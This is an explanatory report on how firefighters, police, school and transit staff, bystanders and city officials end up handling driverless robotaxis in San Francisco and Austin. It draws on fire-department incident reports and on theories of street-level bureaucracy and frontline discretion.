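# How bystanders and public officials come to govern autonomous systems they did not choose

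## Who stands outside the loop, and what does it mean for them to govern?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board. In July 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driverless cars on the streets of 11 American cities and was preparing four more, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Many people who never booked a ride share those streets, and some end up having to handle the cars.

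In late January 2023, a San Francisco fire crew was working on Hayes Street when a car with nobody in it rolled towards the hoses. A firefighter yelled at it twice to stop and banged a fist on the hood. The car kept rolling until the firefighter smashed a window. It belonged to Cruise, which then ran driverless cars in the city alongside Waymo. The firefighter described the incident in an "Unusual Occurrence" report. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, obtained about 15 such reports from the fire department that spring.

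### How a robotaxi service works

Software drives the car. It uses data from cameras and other sensors to predict what nearby road users will do, and steers and brakes accordingly. When it cannot continue safely, it puts the car into a "minimal risk condition", a stable state that usually means stopping. Stopping is a sensible default on most streets, but not when the car is in a fire engine's way.

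Often the software is only uncertain about something, such as whether a light is red or a vehicle counts as a school bus, and the car sends a question over a data link to the company's staff. The industry calls this remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 such agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. The fleet then had more than 3,000 vehicles, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), or more than 40 per agent. Half of the agents were in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. A smaller group based in the United States, the Event Response Team, talks to police and fire crews and handles collisions. Only that team could move a stopped vehicle remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Field crews travel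 to stuck cars, and depot workers charge, clean and repair the fleet.

Outsiders do not know how often the cars need help. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. They refused to disclose how often their staff step in, Markey (2026) told the federal vehicle-safety regulator the following month. The answers remote staff give can matter a good deal. In January 2026, an agent wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that it could pass a school bus, according to preliminary findings by federal crash investigators reported in The Texas Tribune (2026).

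### In the loop, on the loop, outside the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually sort the people around an automated system by their place in its "loop", the cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts. When a human is in the loop, the system waits for that person's decision, approval or correction. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. Humans are out of the loop when the system acts with nobody approving or watching. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "in the loop" idea to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorizes grave actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data.

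Robotaxis fit this scheme fairly well if one looks only at the company's own people. Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, separates two jobs by who is supposed to notice trouble. A decider, who is close to being in the loop, responds when the car notices a problem and asks, while a supervisor, who is on the loop, must notice the problem and intervene. A remote agent who answers a question about a traffic light is in the loop for that decision, but nobody can be on the loop for every car at once when there are more than 40 cars for each agent on duty.

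Koopman, an engineer with about 30 years in self-driving safety, lists six roles: operating the equipment, supervising, deciding, responding to incidents, standing by and maintaining. The firefighter's actions on Hayes Street closely resembled incident response. But Koopman's list covers jobs that make a service run, and nobody had given the firefighter that job. He mentions city emergency crews as people a remote worker may call to a crash, and other road users mainly as potential victims. The in/on/out scheme has the same gap because it classifies people by their part in running the system, so it leaves out anyone who has none.

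These people stand outside the loop because an autonomous system affects them but they are not its user, supervisor, developer or operator (the company that runs the fleet and answers for it). Automation researchers use the similar phrase "out-of-the-loop" for a different problem, in which a supervisor loses track of what the machine is doing. Unlike the firefighter, who never had a place in the loop, this supervisor had one and lost it. Mitchell and colleagues fear that users of AI agents, software that takes actions in outside systems with little step-by-step supervision, could lose track in the same way.

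The nearest existing term is "non-occupants", which *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) applies to anyone around a vehicle while it is operating. The term suits the paper's question of who must keep pedestrians and cyclists safe, but it is too narrow for the question of control, because a transport official who writes to the state about stalled cars may never have been near one.

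### Four groups

Bystanders are private people who meet the system by chance, and they have the least information about it. One witness in San Francisco complained in Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023), "You can't make eye contact with it." Bystanders can still learn something by waiting and watching. The same article describes Robert Foster, who was riding behind a Cruise car in Austin when it drifted into the bike lane. He stayed at the intersection to see whether it would happen again, and within minutes two more Cruise cars turned into the same lane. A bystander can film, complain, move aside or block the system's path, but none of this obliges the company to respond.

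First responders (firefighters, police, paramedics) encounter the cars when a failure can do the most harm. Police officials in four cities told PERF, a police research organization, that the vehicles struggle with irregular street closures and do not always respond properly to an officer directing traffic. First responders can close streets and drive some of the vehicles themselves. On 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire in downtown Austin, a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and a police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage. First responders also have legal authority to give a human driver orders, but when a car is empty, they have to reach someone at the company first. In April 2023 a crew on Pine Street in San Francisco had to pound on a Cruise car until its window rolled down and they could speak by radio to an employee, who apologized for the "inconvenience". The car still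 did not move at once. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told a public meeting that August that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles", in remarks that KALW (2023) broadcast.

Transit staff, road crews and school workers get less attention, though they may be better placed to notice repeated problems because they work the same routes and sites day after day. Their tools are mostly signals that a driver has to read, such as cones, tape and a bus's folding stop sign. In March 2023, after a windstorm in San Francisco, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape into fallen overhead wires belonging to Muni, the city's transit system. A firefighter said one of the cars continued for half a block with the wire dragging at its roof. In Austin, school district officials found that Waymo cars kept passing school buses with their stop signs out. At a meeting in November 2025, they asked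 Waymo to keep its cars off the road during pick-up and drop-off hours, and the company refused. The district could also write tickets because it had its own police department, but most road crews and bus drivers can only report to a manager and hope the manager passes the complaint on.

Of the people outside the loop, city officials have the best view of the overall pattern of incidents, though they see the least of any single one. Austin began tracking problems with self-driving cars in 2023 and had logged 230 by March 2026, from near misses to cars that failed to follow police officers' directions. Officials can meet with companies, train their own crews and write to the state, and they also control things that a fleet needs. In a 2023 resolution, San Francisco's 11 supervisors unanimously conceded that the city largely lacked permitting authority over the cars, but noted that it did have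 a say over charging sites, curb space and fee waivers.

That concession reflects how the United States divides the work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, writes vehicle safety standards and investigates defects. On a single day in June 2026, it issued 14 final rules removing obsolete text from those standards, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). State agencies decide whether a company may carry passengers. In California, the Public Utilities Commission does this. In Texas, since the end of May 2026, a company needs authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles. It must also certify that its cars can obey traffic law and must submit a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. Cities have the least authority. In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating autonomous vehicles, which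 lawyers call preemption, and California also regulates the cars at state level.

### What counts as governing

Governing a system here means acting to change how it behaves or the terms on which it may operate. This definition is broader than issuing licences, which almost nobody in these four groups does. People outside the loop can govern in five ways.

People outside the loop can intervene on the spot, as the Hayes Street firefighter did. In 2026, a Dallas County deputy constable intervened with less damage when an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. The deputy climbed in and drove it away, according to body camera video described in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026). People outside the loop can also record what happened, in a fire department form or on a city dashboard, or use powers they already hold. The Austin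 school district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August 2025 and March 2026. Waymo paid each on time, but the violations continued for months, which suggests that fines can be a weak deterrent for a company running a fleet.

People outside the loop can press for new rules. In July 2026 a San Francisco supervisor was seeking fines for companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). In Portland, firefighters wanted the City Council to deal with their concerns before Waymo's cars arrived, as Z100 Portland's *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo* (2026) reported on 2 December.

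People outside the loop can also grant or withhold acceptance. After the Austin shooting, an onlooker said on video that the blocked street was why "we should not have self-driving cars", while a spokesperson for the county's paramedics said that crews had trained for such a case and had resolved it quickly. Some people withhold acceptance by physically intervening. KQED found that the activist group Safe Street Rebel had disabled dozens of driverless cars in San Francisco by setting a traffic cone on the hood, which both protested the cars and stopped them.

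Taken alone, the smashed window on Hayes Street changed what one car did on one day. But The Drive's *SF Firefighters Smash Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Window* (2023) reported that within days the San Francisco County Transportation Authority described the incident in a letter to the Public Utilities Commission, asking the state to hold off on expanding the service until the companies met certain conditions. The routes influence one another. One could object that a fist on a hood is a reflex and that calling it government inflates the word, but the wider definition is useful mainly because it lets one follow an incident from the street to the regulator.

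The definition needs a limit, since the cars affect nearly everyone in these cities in some way. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio on the night of 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. A motorist who waited behind one of them until the road cleared and then drove home was affected by the car but did not govern it. If the same motorist had sent the city a video, that would count as recording. In Austin, the officer who moved the Waymo governed it, but the ambulance driver who took another street did not.

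Adapting to a machine can be the opposite of governing it. Borenstein and his co-authors discuss a proposal that cyclists carry electronic devices so that autonomous vehicles can detect them more easily. They object that this shifts responsibility for safety from the manufacturer to the cyclist. A cyclist who complies adapts to the car without changing anything about it.

### Knowledge without authority

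The people who know most directly how these cars fail usually have the least formal authority over them. Every firefighter who spoke to Mission Local in 2023 wanted the cars off the streets until the companies had fixed them, but no fire department or other local body could order their removal.

There is a case for leaving regulation to state or federal agencies, which can, in principle, weigh the failures against the benefits across a whole fleet. A fire crew deals with the cars that drive into fire scenes and hears nothing of the trips that go well. Travis County, which includes Austin, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024, and the city recorded two that involved a self-driving car. Such collisions were a small part of the area's traffic problems, though the comparison shows little about relative safety without the miles driven. Supporters of the Texas ban on city rules also argued that the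 industry could not grow without it.

A regulator can act on failures only if it learns of them. In reports from April 2023, San Francisco firefighters were already calling driverless cars' incursions into emergency scenes a "daily occurrence". When NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers on 8 July 2026 about these incursions and about driverless cars blocking ambulances, it called the trend "recent".

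## What does research on frontline public workers explain about this?

A firefighter who smashes a car's window to stop it is filling a gap in the rules, and public workers have long done the same in other settings. The political scientist Michael Lipsky began to work out why in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969). In his book *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argues that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges make much of the policy that they officially only carry out.

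### Why the front line makes policy

Lipsky uses the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public workers who deal directly with the public and have real latitude in applying policy. His argument starts from the fact that they have too many cases and too little time for each. An observer found that one court handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less each. A police officer breaking up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it, and so arrests both people. Extra staff help less than one would expect, because better service attracts more demand. Lipsky compares this to the Long Island Expressway, where added lanes attracted enough new drivers to bring the traffic jam back.

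The goals of the work also conflict. Police have to keep order and enforce the law, which can require different actions in the same situation. When nobody can say exactly what a good result would be, managers struggle to measure performance and have less control over workers.

That leaves the worker with discretion, meaning room to choose when the rules allow several actions or do not settle what to do. More rules do not necessarily reduce it. Police have so many laws to enforce that they could not arrest everyone they see breaking one, so they have to choose whom to arrest. Other situations are too complicated to script. Lipsky thought officers would probably refuse to patrol if they had to follow written instructions for every hostile encounter.

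Workers cope by building routines. They limit demand, lower their own idea of what the job requires, and sort the people they serve into types they can handle quickly. A legal-aid lawyer with 80 to 100 clients may be actively working for about a dozen. Each shortcut is small, but the public deals with the agency mostly through them, so in Lipsky's words these shortcuts "effectively become the public policies" that workers carry out.

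One of his examples is a rule that officials wrote to remove discretion. In December 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the Boston Housing Authority adopted the "1-2-3 rule". Staff were to offer each applicant a place only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused all three went to the bottom of the list. Many employees disliked sending people to projects where they did not want to live, and they worried most about the elderly, poor white applicants whom they had traditionally favored. So they read the rule's exceptions generously. They told favored applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Some project managers did not report vacancies to the central office, and the integration plan failed.

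*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky pays too little attention to senior managers, who have considerable discretion themselves and influence how much their staff have. This objection is even stronger for robotaxis, because much of what the cars do depends on choices people made far from the street.

### From the street to the software

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, by the Dutch scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002), describes how computers shifted discretion within large public agencies. Officials who had judged cases face to face began working at screens, where software partly structured their decisions. In some agencies, officials then stopped handling individual cases altogether, and system analysts and software designers became the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis call this a system-level bureaucracy. They thought it had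 nearly perfected the application of the law, but they asked who would check the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would get a fair hearing.

Robotaxis have brought a similar change to taxi driving. A human taxi driver decides on the spot how to get out of a fire engine's way. For a robotaxi, the people who designed and trained the software made most of that decision beforehand, and a remote agent may make some of the rest.

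Researchers still disagree about whether computers reduce discretion overall. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) review the dispute in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* and conclude that AI moves discretion between levels of an institution rather than simply increasing or reducing it. They draw on an older idea about organizations, that rigid rules push human judgment towards whatever the rules leave uncertain. Their focus is city government, but with robotaxis, people outside the organization that wrote the rules, such as a fire crew, may have to deal with the uncertainty.

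Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019), in *Street-Level Algorithms*, explain why software leaves so much uncertainty unresolved. They define a "street-level algorithm" as a system that makes decisions about people in the gap between a general policy and a particular case, as content moderation systems do. A police officer facing an unforeseen case can reconsider the rule's purpose before acting, whereas an algorithm applies its existing criteria, which its designers can at best revise after the decision. An algorithm's decisions in new or unusual cases therefore tend to look senseless to onlookers.

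On Hayes Street, the firefighter could see at once that the car must not reach the hoses, even if the ordinary rules of driving allowed it. If Cruise's software had no suitable response, the company could only add one later. A remote agent can apply human judgment during the event, but only if the question reaches the agent in time and the agent understands the scene. In Austin, the question did reach an agent, who wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus.

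Uniformity adds to the problem. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) discusses the argument that public services stay steady partly because workers with different moral outlooks correct one another. Schmitz and Bryson worry that widespread use of AI could reduce that variety. A bad human driver is a problem on one street at a time, but a fleet running the same software has little variety, so one car's mistake can recur in the next, as it did with the Cruise cars in Austin's bike lane.

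### Discretion as a limited budget

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) turns the scarcity Lipsky described into a mathematical model. A worker follows a default rule but may override it up to a fixed number of times before a deadline. In each period, two households need help and only one can get it. The default serves the worse-off household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and an override then brings a gain, Δ. The worker must decide whether to use an override now or save it for later.

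Write τ for the periods left, including the current one, k for the overrides left, and V for the total welfare that the worker can expect from a given position. The best policy is to override whenever

$$\Delta \ge V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1)$$

The right-hand side is the value of saving one more override for later. The worker uses an override now only if the gain exceeds this threshold. With two periods and one override left, the threshold is the gain the worker could expect from having the override in the last period. The threshold is lower when the worker has more overrides left.

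According to the main theorem, how often the best worker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains. Doubling every possible gain does not change the override rate, because it also doubles the value of waiting. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous (a "fat tail"), the worker does better to save overrides for rare emergencies. If the gains are all much alike (a "thin tail"), waiting is unlikely to turn up anything better, so the worker may as well use overrides early and routinely.

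Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formula to follow in those years, so the researchers reconstructed a default by training a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household. They counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as a use of discretion.

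Caseworkers' choices varied with the supply of places. The odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower after a week in which about four more households than usual had left transitional housing, and 16 percent higher after a week in which about six more than usual had left the shelters. Caseworkers also went against the tree's predictions more often on Mondays, when the odds of doing so were 24 percent higher than from Tuesday to Friday.

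These records fit the idea that workers ration their judgment, but they are fairly weak support for the model. Pokharel and colleagues call the result about places a consistency check, since any theory in which scarcity matters would predict it. The Monday pattern could come from staffing, or from harder cases piling up over the weekend. And because no caseworker saw the tree's prediction, some "overrides" may only reflect facts about a household that the tree left out.

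### An invented example: the blocked street

The model is still a useful way to think about a blocked street. All the numbers in the following illustrative case are made up.

A fire engine on its way to a kitchen fire finds an empty robotaxi blocking a narrow street. The crew can call the company and wait for it to clear the car, which takes one minute half the time and nine minutes the other half. A firefighter can get in and drive the car aside in two minutes, but the engine then goes on without her, so the crew reaches the fire one person short. The engine can also back out and use another street, which takes four minutes and keeps the crew together.

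Being one person short matters only if something else goes wrong, such as a jammed hydrant, where her help would save four minutes. If that happens at one fire in four, leaving her behind adds an average of one minute per fire. The average rises to three minutes if it happens at three fires in four. The table adds this time to the average delay.

| Choice (invented figures, in minutes) | Average delay | Total if hydrant trouble is unlikely | Total if hydrant trouble is likely |
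|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the company, however long it takes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Move the car at once | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Take another street at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait one minute, then move the car | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Wait one minute, then take another street | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In both situations the crew does best to give the company one minute. After that, its best choice depends on the threshold. Moving the car saves two minutes compared with the detour, but the crew gives up one minute of later help when hydrant trouble is unlikely and three minutes when it is likely. The crew should therefore move the car when trouble is unlikely and take the detour when it is likely.

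Crews don't do this calculation in traffic. After a few such calls, though, somebody at the station will probably say "give them a minute, then move it", and the crew will have the kind of routine Lipsky described. The routine also depends heavily on the company operating the car. If its staff always cleared the car within a minute, the crew wouldn't need to touch it. The harm from delay probably has a fatter tail in real emergencies than in these numbers, since a few minutes usually matter little but occasionally decide whether someone lives. Pokharel and colleagues expect workers in settings like this, including intensive care triage, to save their overrides for the worst cases.

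### Where the theory fits and where it breaks

Much of what crews do with driverless cars seems to fit Lipsky's account of frontline work. Firefighters in San Francisco smashed a window, and officers in Texas drove empty Waymos out of the way. These actions determined what happened to driverless cars on those streets, though no legislature had voted on them. Lipsky also noticed that agencies sometimes adopt their workers' habits as official procedure. Police used to ignore residents who illegally opened fire hydrants on hot days, and some departments later handed out spray caps for the hydrants. Travis County paramedics had similarly trained for a blocked route by the time of the Austin shooting, though that training may have come as much from industry advice as from the crews' own experience.

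Lipsky's account also fits this case poorly because his workers are at the end of a chain of command. For example, a legislature passes a housing program, an agency writes rules for it, and a clerk applies them to a family. No such chain connects Waymo to a fire crew. The crew is carrying out its own department's policy, which is to reach the fire, and Waymo's policy is an obstacle to that.

Robotaxis also differ from the clients Lipsky describes. Those clients mostly cannot choose the agency that deals with them, whereas with driverless cars it is the worker who did not choose the encounter. Workers control clients through waiting rooms, forms and displays of authority, and police use a loud voice and a hand on the nightstick. These methods work because people can feel intimidated or hope for better treatment, which a robotaxi cannot.

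The firefighter did not join the department to supervise cars, either. The frontline workers Lipsky describes can bargain with the managers who burden them, because those managers depend on them. Police officers who dislike a captain can stop making vice arrests, or write so many parking tickets that the public complains. A fire crew lacks this kind of leverage over a robotaxi company, because refusing to deal with stuck cars would mainly delay its own engine.

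The closest parallel in the research on AI and public services is probably *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a two-year study inside a child welfare agency. Caseworkers there had to do extra "repair work" because the agency's algorithms functioned badly. Firefighters who clear autonomous cars do repair work too. But the caseworkers' own agency used the algorithms, so caseworkers could complain to managers who had some say over them.

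Lipsky's theory can cover the crews if one drops the assumption that discretion comes down a chain of command. A fire department gives its crews authority over an emergency scene. When the company's software and staff leave a decision unmade there, the crew uses that authority to make it, and the company never has to ask for help. Bovens and Zouridis saw discretion move from officials to designers. Here some of it moves back, to people who work for a different organization.

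The agencies in Lipsky's book employ the people they overload, so they have some reason to notice. But a stuck robotaxi takes up the time of a fire crew that the company doesn't employ, and the company may save the cost of sending its own staff. If the lesson of the Long Island Expressway holds, crews that get good at clearing stuck cars could make those cars easier for a company to tolerate. Nobody has shown that this happens, and fines, bad publicity and broken windows all give companies reasons to keep their cars from getting stuck.

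Lipsky could take for granted that the habits of a welfare office become its policy, because one agency employs everyone who has them. People outside the loop need records for this to happen. A fire crew's way of stopping an autonomous car changes the fleet only if somebody records it and the company or a regulator then acts. Otherwise, two fire stations can treat the same company's cars in opposite ways without any change to the software.

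With these changes, the theory fits transit workers and school staff reasonably well, but it does not explain the actions of a pedestrian who blocks a robotaxi. The pedestrian does not work for an agency and has no caseload or authority over the street.

### What goes wrong when the front line decides

Nothing in Lipsky's theory guarantees that workers will use their discretion for good reasons. The Boston clerks stretched an exception to get around a rule they disliked and keep housing segregated. Doctors at Veterans Administration hospitals used the same technique for a better purpose. The rules barred them from treating outpatients, except for tests and other care before a planned admission, so the doctors apparently put patients on the pre-admission list without expecting to admit them. When the system began to allow outpatient care, the list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to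 73 in five months.

Bias can also come from the work itself. Overloaded workers have to decide who gets their attention, and they can easily fall back on the prejudices of the society around them. Lipsky notes that police tend to be lenient with offenders who seem sorry and harsh with those who show disrespect. Offenders see unfairness in what the officer considers a sensible reading of the situation.

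An earlier study of the St. Louis records, *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), found that caseworkers mostly departed from simple rules for less vulnerable households. Households they moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more than a randomly chosen household would have, and those they moved down to a shelter did not lose significantly more than average. This looks like skilled judgment, although the gains are a computer model's estimates of what would have happened otherwise. The simple rules are less reassuring, because the decision tree that best predicted placement in transitional housing treated households differently depending on whether a man or a woman headed them. The tree cannot show why, and the caseworkers may have had good reasons.

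With driverless cars, the companies would probably be the first to face uneven treatment. An officer could ticket one firm's cars and wave another's through, or one crew might break a window where another would wait for the company. The greater harm is to people elsewhere who wait longer for help while a crew deals with a stuck car. Neither they nor the company has any say in how the crew divides its time.

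Outsiders will find these choices hard to check. Goldsmith and Yang point out that the more workers tailor decisions to circumstances, the less auditors can compare those decisions with a standard. They cite a 2007 Dutch study in which a computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion the workers had used. A log of robotaxi incidents can omit the same kind of information. It might record that an officer moved a car at 2:10, but not whether the officer had first tried to reach the company or whether the next street was clear. Whether unelected workers should make such choices at all is a separate question of legitimacy.

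### Who takes the blame

According to Schmitz and Bryson, public officials give up some of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they carry little or no personal blame for decisions that comply with the rules. A firefighter who improvises with another organization's car may lose that protection, because no rule told her what to do.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical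 tank, and managers had put up with a faulty filter for weeks.

The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the woman in the driver's seat might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's own safety features were switched off while the software drove. The woman may have been partly to blame, since there were questions about whether she had been watching her phone, but she was blamed well before the software was.

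Elish also considers people outside the loop, the drivers who shared the road with Google's self-driving cars. Google's published accident records for these cars between 2015 and 2017 attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers, and a surprising number were rear-end crashes. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. If so, those drivers took the blame for a misunderstanding that the cars had helped to cause. But stop-and-go traffic might explain the pattern just as well.

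The concept probably also applies to fire crews and police officers in some cases. If a firefighter moves a robotaxi and it rolls into a cyclist, the first news stories will be about the firefighter. If a crew instead waits for the company and a patient dies, the stories may be about the delay. In both cases the crew was the nearest visible human and had little control over how the car came to be there. Bystanders are more exposed to blame because a pedestrian who steps in has no employer to defend them.

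Emergency workers have a defense that the Uber driver lacked, since they belong to an organization that keeps its own records and can speak for them. Elish's counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25, suggests that this matters. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the mid-1980s, which became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer, not the technicians. A crew that writes up an incident, as the Hayes Street firefighter did, can put its own account on record before others assign blame.

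## What happens when a driverless vehicle enters an emergency scene?

On the afternoon of April 20, 2023, a Cruise car drove into a fire scene on Sacramento Street in San Francisco. It stopped beside one engine, then crept towards the firefighters and a hose that fed the engine in front of the building. An officer had the driver of the first engine chock a front tire, which held the car, and then phoned Cruise's emergency number. It took about eight to ten minutes for a company operator to back the car out, while the officer stopped traffic to make room.

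The officer's account is in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022) file, which runs from April 2022 into the summer of 2023. The reports are now out of date, since Cruise suspended its driverless service in October 2023 and Waymo has kept updating its software. But the crews often noted the time, so readers can follow an encounter step by step and see how long each step took.

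### What the car picks up

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) sort incidents like this one by the stage of the driving software that probably failed. The perception stage turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers) into a picture of the surroundings. The planning stage chooses a path based on forecasts of where everything will move, and the control stage steers and brakes.

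Emergency scenes are hard for driverless vehicles to interpret because many of the objects there convey instructions. A person knows that yellow tape means "keep out". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that software might treat the same tape as flimsy plastic that cannot damage the car. A similar problem arose with hoses in June 2022, when a driverless car stopped completely in front of water-filled hoses at a fire on Anza Street, then sped up to 10 or 15 miles per hour and drove over them. It had apparently detected something in the road without recognizing why it mattered.

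Emergency lights and sirens could make driverless cars stop in the road instead of clearing the way. A veteran firefighter told Mission Local that the cars "just stop dead in the middle of the road". In June 2023, a Waymo stopped on a freeway in front of a fire engine responding to a call, and the crew switched off their emergency lights so that it would drive on. Another crew did the same nine days later, when a Waymo facing their engine on a narrow street would not move.

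To follow hand signals, the software has to recognize the gesture and decide whether the person making it has any authority. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that read traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. It still misread roughly one gesture in 33, and its developers tested it under controlled conditions on a standard set of gestures. Nobody knows how well such methods would work in smoke or with a fire engine blocking half the view. An independent review by the testing company TÜV SÜD found that some commercial robotaxis now respond to police gestures, so the problem has probably shrunk since 2023.

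When a driverless car doesn't recognize an emergency scene, responders lose time trying to direct it. On February 9, 2023, after an explosion in San Francisco's Sunset District, a police officer shouted at a Waymo car to stay and lit a flare in front of it, but the car kept inching toward a fire hose. Officers eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection.

### Why doubt ends in a stop

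When the software cannot resolve an uncertainty, it falls back on the minimal risk condition. Typically the car slows, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, but as Tandon and colleagues point out, this approach assumes that everyone else can adapt to the stopped car.

Before dawn on April 5, 2022, San Francisco's Engine 12 was on its way to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The engine's driver would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car coming the other way stopped alongside the truck and blocked the street. The garbage collector saw the problem, ran to the truck and moved it, but the Cruise car had no driver nearby who could do the same.

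A stopped driverless car can also keep a crew from using its equipment. At 3:50 a.m. on July 14, 2023, flames were coming from a top-floor window of an occupied apartment building on Post Street. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the street with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where Truck 5 could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, gave up on the ladder and parked on the far side. The Cruise car then drove off. Recording this as a 30-second delay would leave out the fact that the crew had lost its ladder for the first part of the fire.

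### How remote assistance works

A stopped driverless vehicle may send its company a request for help, and what it does while waiting depends on the company. Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers, one of Aurora's driverless trucks should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. A Waymo that requests confirmation before crossing an intersection waits there for the answer.

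Waymo described its system in a letter to the senator that February. The car's request goes to an available agent trained for that kind of task, such as checking whether the car is empty or suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent sends advice, which the software can reject, and then returns to a pool. The agent's next request usually comes from a different car. An answer takes seconds on average, and the car has usually resolved the problem before it arrives.

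The greater concern in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is the delay in the data link. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, and other companies reported delays of 80 to 300. The delay could matter if an agent has to judge a gap in moving traffic, but a fraction of a second makes no practical difference to a fire crew that has been waiting eight minutes. The senator's staff acknowledged that no research has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous.

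A more serious limitation for emergency scenes is that the agents do not watch the cars. They respond when the software sends a request, so a car about to drive over a hose may never send one if its software detects no problem. Somebody at the scene then has to contact the company.

Even a remote agent who understands the problem may be unable to move the car. In April 2023 a Waymo stopped ten feet from a ladder truck on Roanoke Street, where parked cars left only one lane. An officer asked the operator to direct it into an adjacent driveway. The operator replied, "yes, I understand," but the car stayed put, so the truck backed out and took another street. Waymo's agents suggest paths but do not drive. The company has built a tool that lets specialists roll a stopped car off a high-speed road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its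 remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

Remote driving might have cleared Roanoke Street sooner, but it depends on a good connection, and the remote driver sees only what the cameras show. Companies that let remote agents only advise the car argue that it can then refuse a dangerous suggestion. Markey's staff doubt this protection is reliable, because a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that it could.

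### Reaching the company and moving the car

In San Francisco, crews could try the intercom inside the car or call a company hotline. They often had to knock on a window until it rolled down before they could use the intercom, and to get through on the hotline they needed the right number and someone to pick up. The table gives examples of what happened next.

| Date in 2023 | What the crew reported | Time |
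|---|---|---|
| January 24 | A Cruise car stopped on a hose at a sidewalk fire, and the crew reached an operator by intercom | 5 more minutes before it moved |
| March 21 | A Waymo turned across a battalion chief's path and stopped, and nobody answered when the chief later knocked | About 1 minute |
| June 7 | A Waymo blocked a fire station during a medical call, and the crew had to get it put into manual mode | More than 8 minutes |
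| June 15 | A Waymo stopped on a narrow street, so the crew backed out and took another route | About 4 minutes |
| June 19 | A Cruise car boxed in an engine after a fire, outside Cruise's own parking lot | More than 10 minutes, with no response from the company |

Crews filed these reports when something had gone wrong, so the encounters are not typical. But they show that crews could still have to wait after finding a company employee. On June 19, Cruise workers were at the parking lot, but they said someone had to come from the main campus to move the car.

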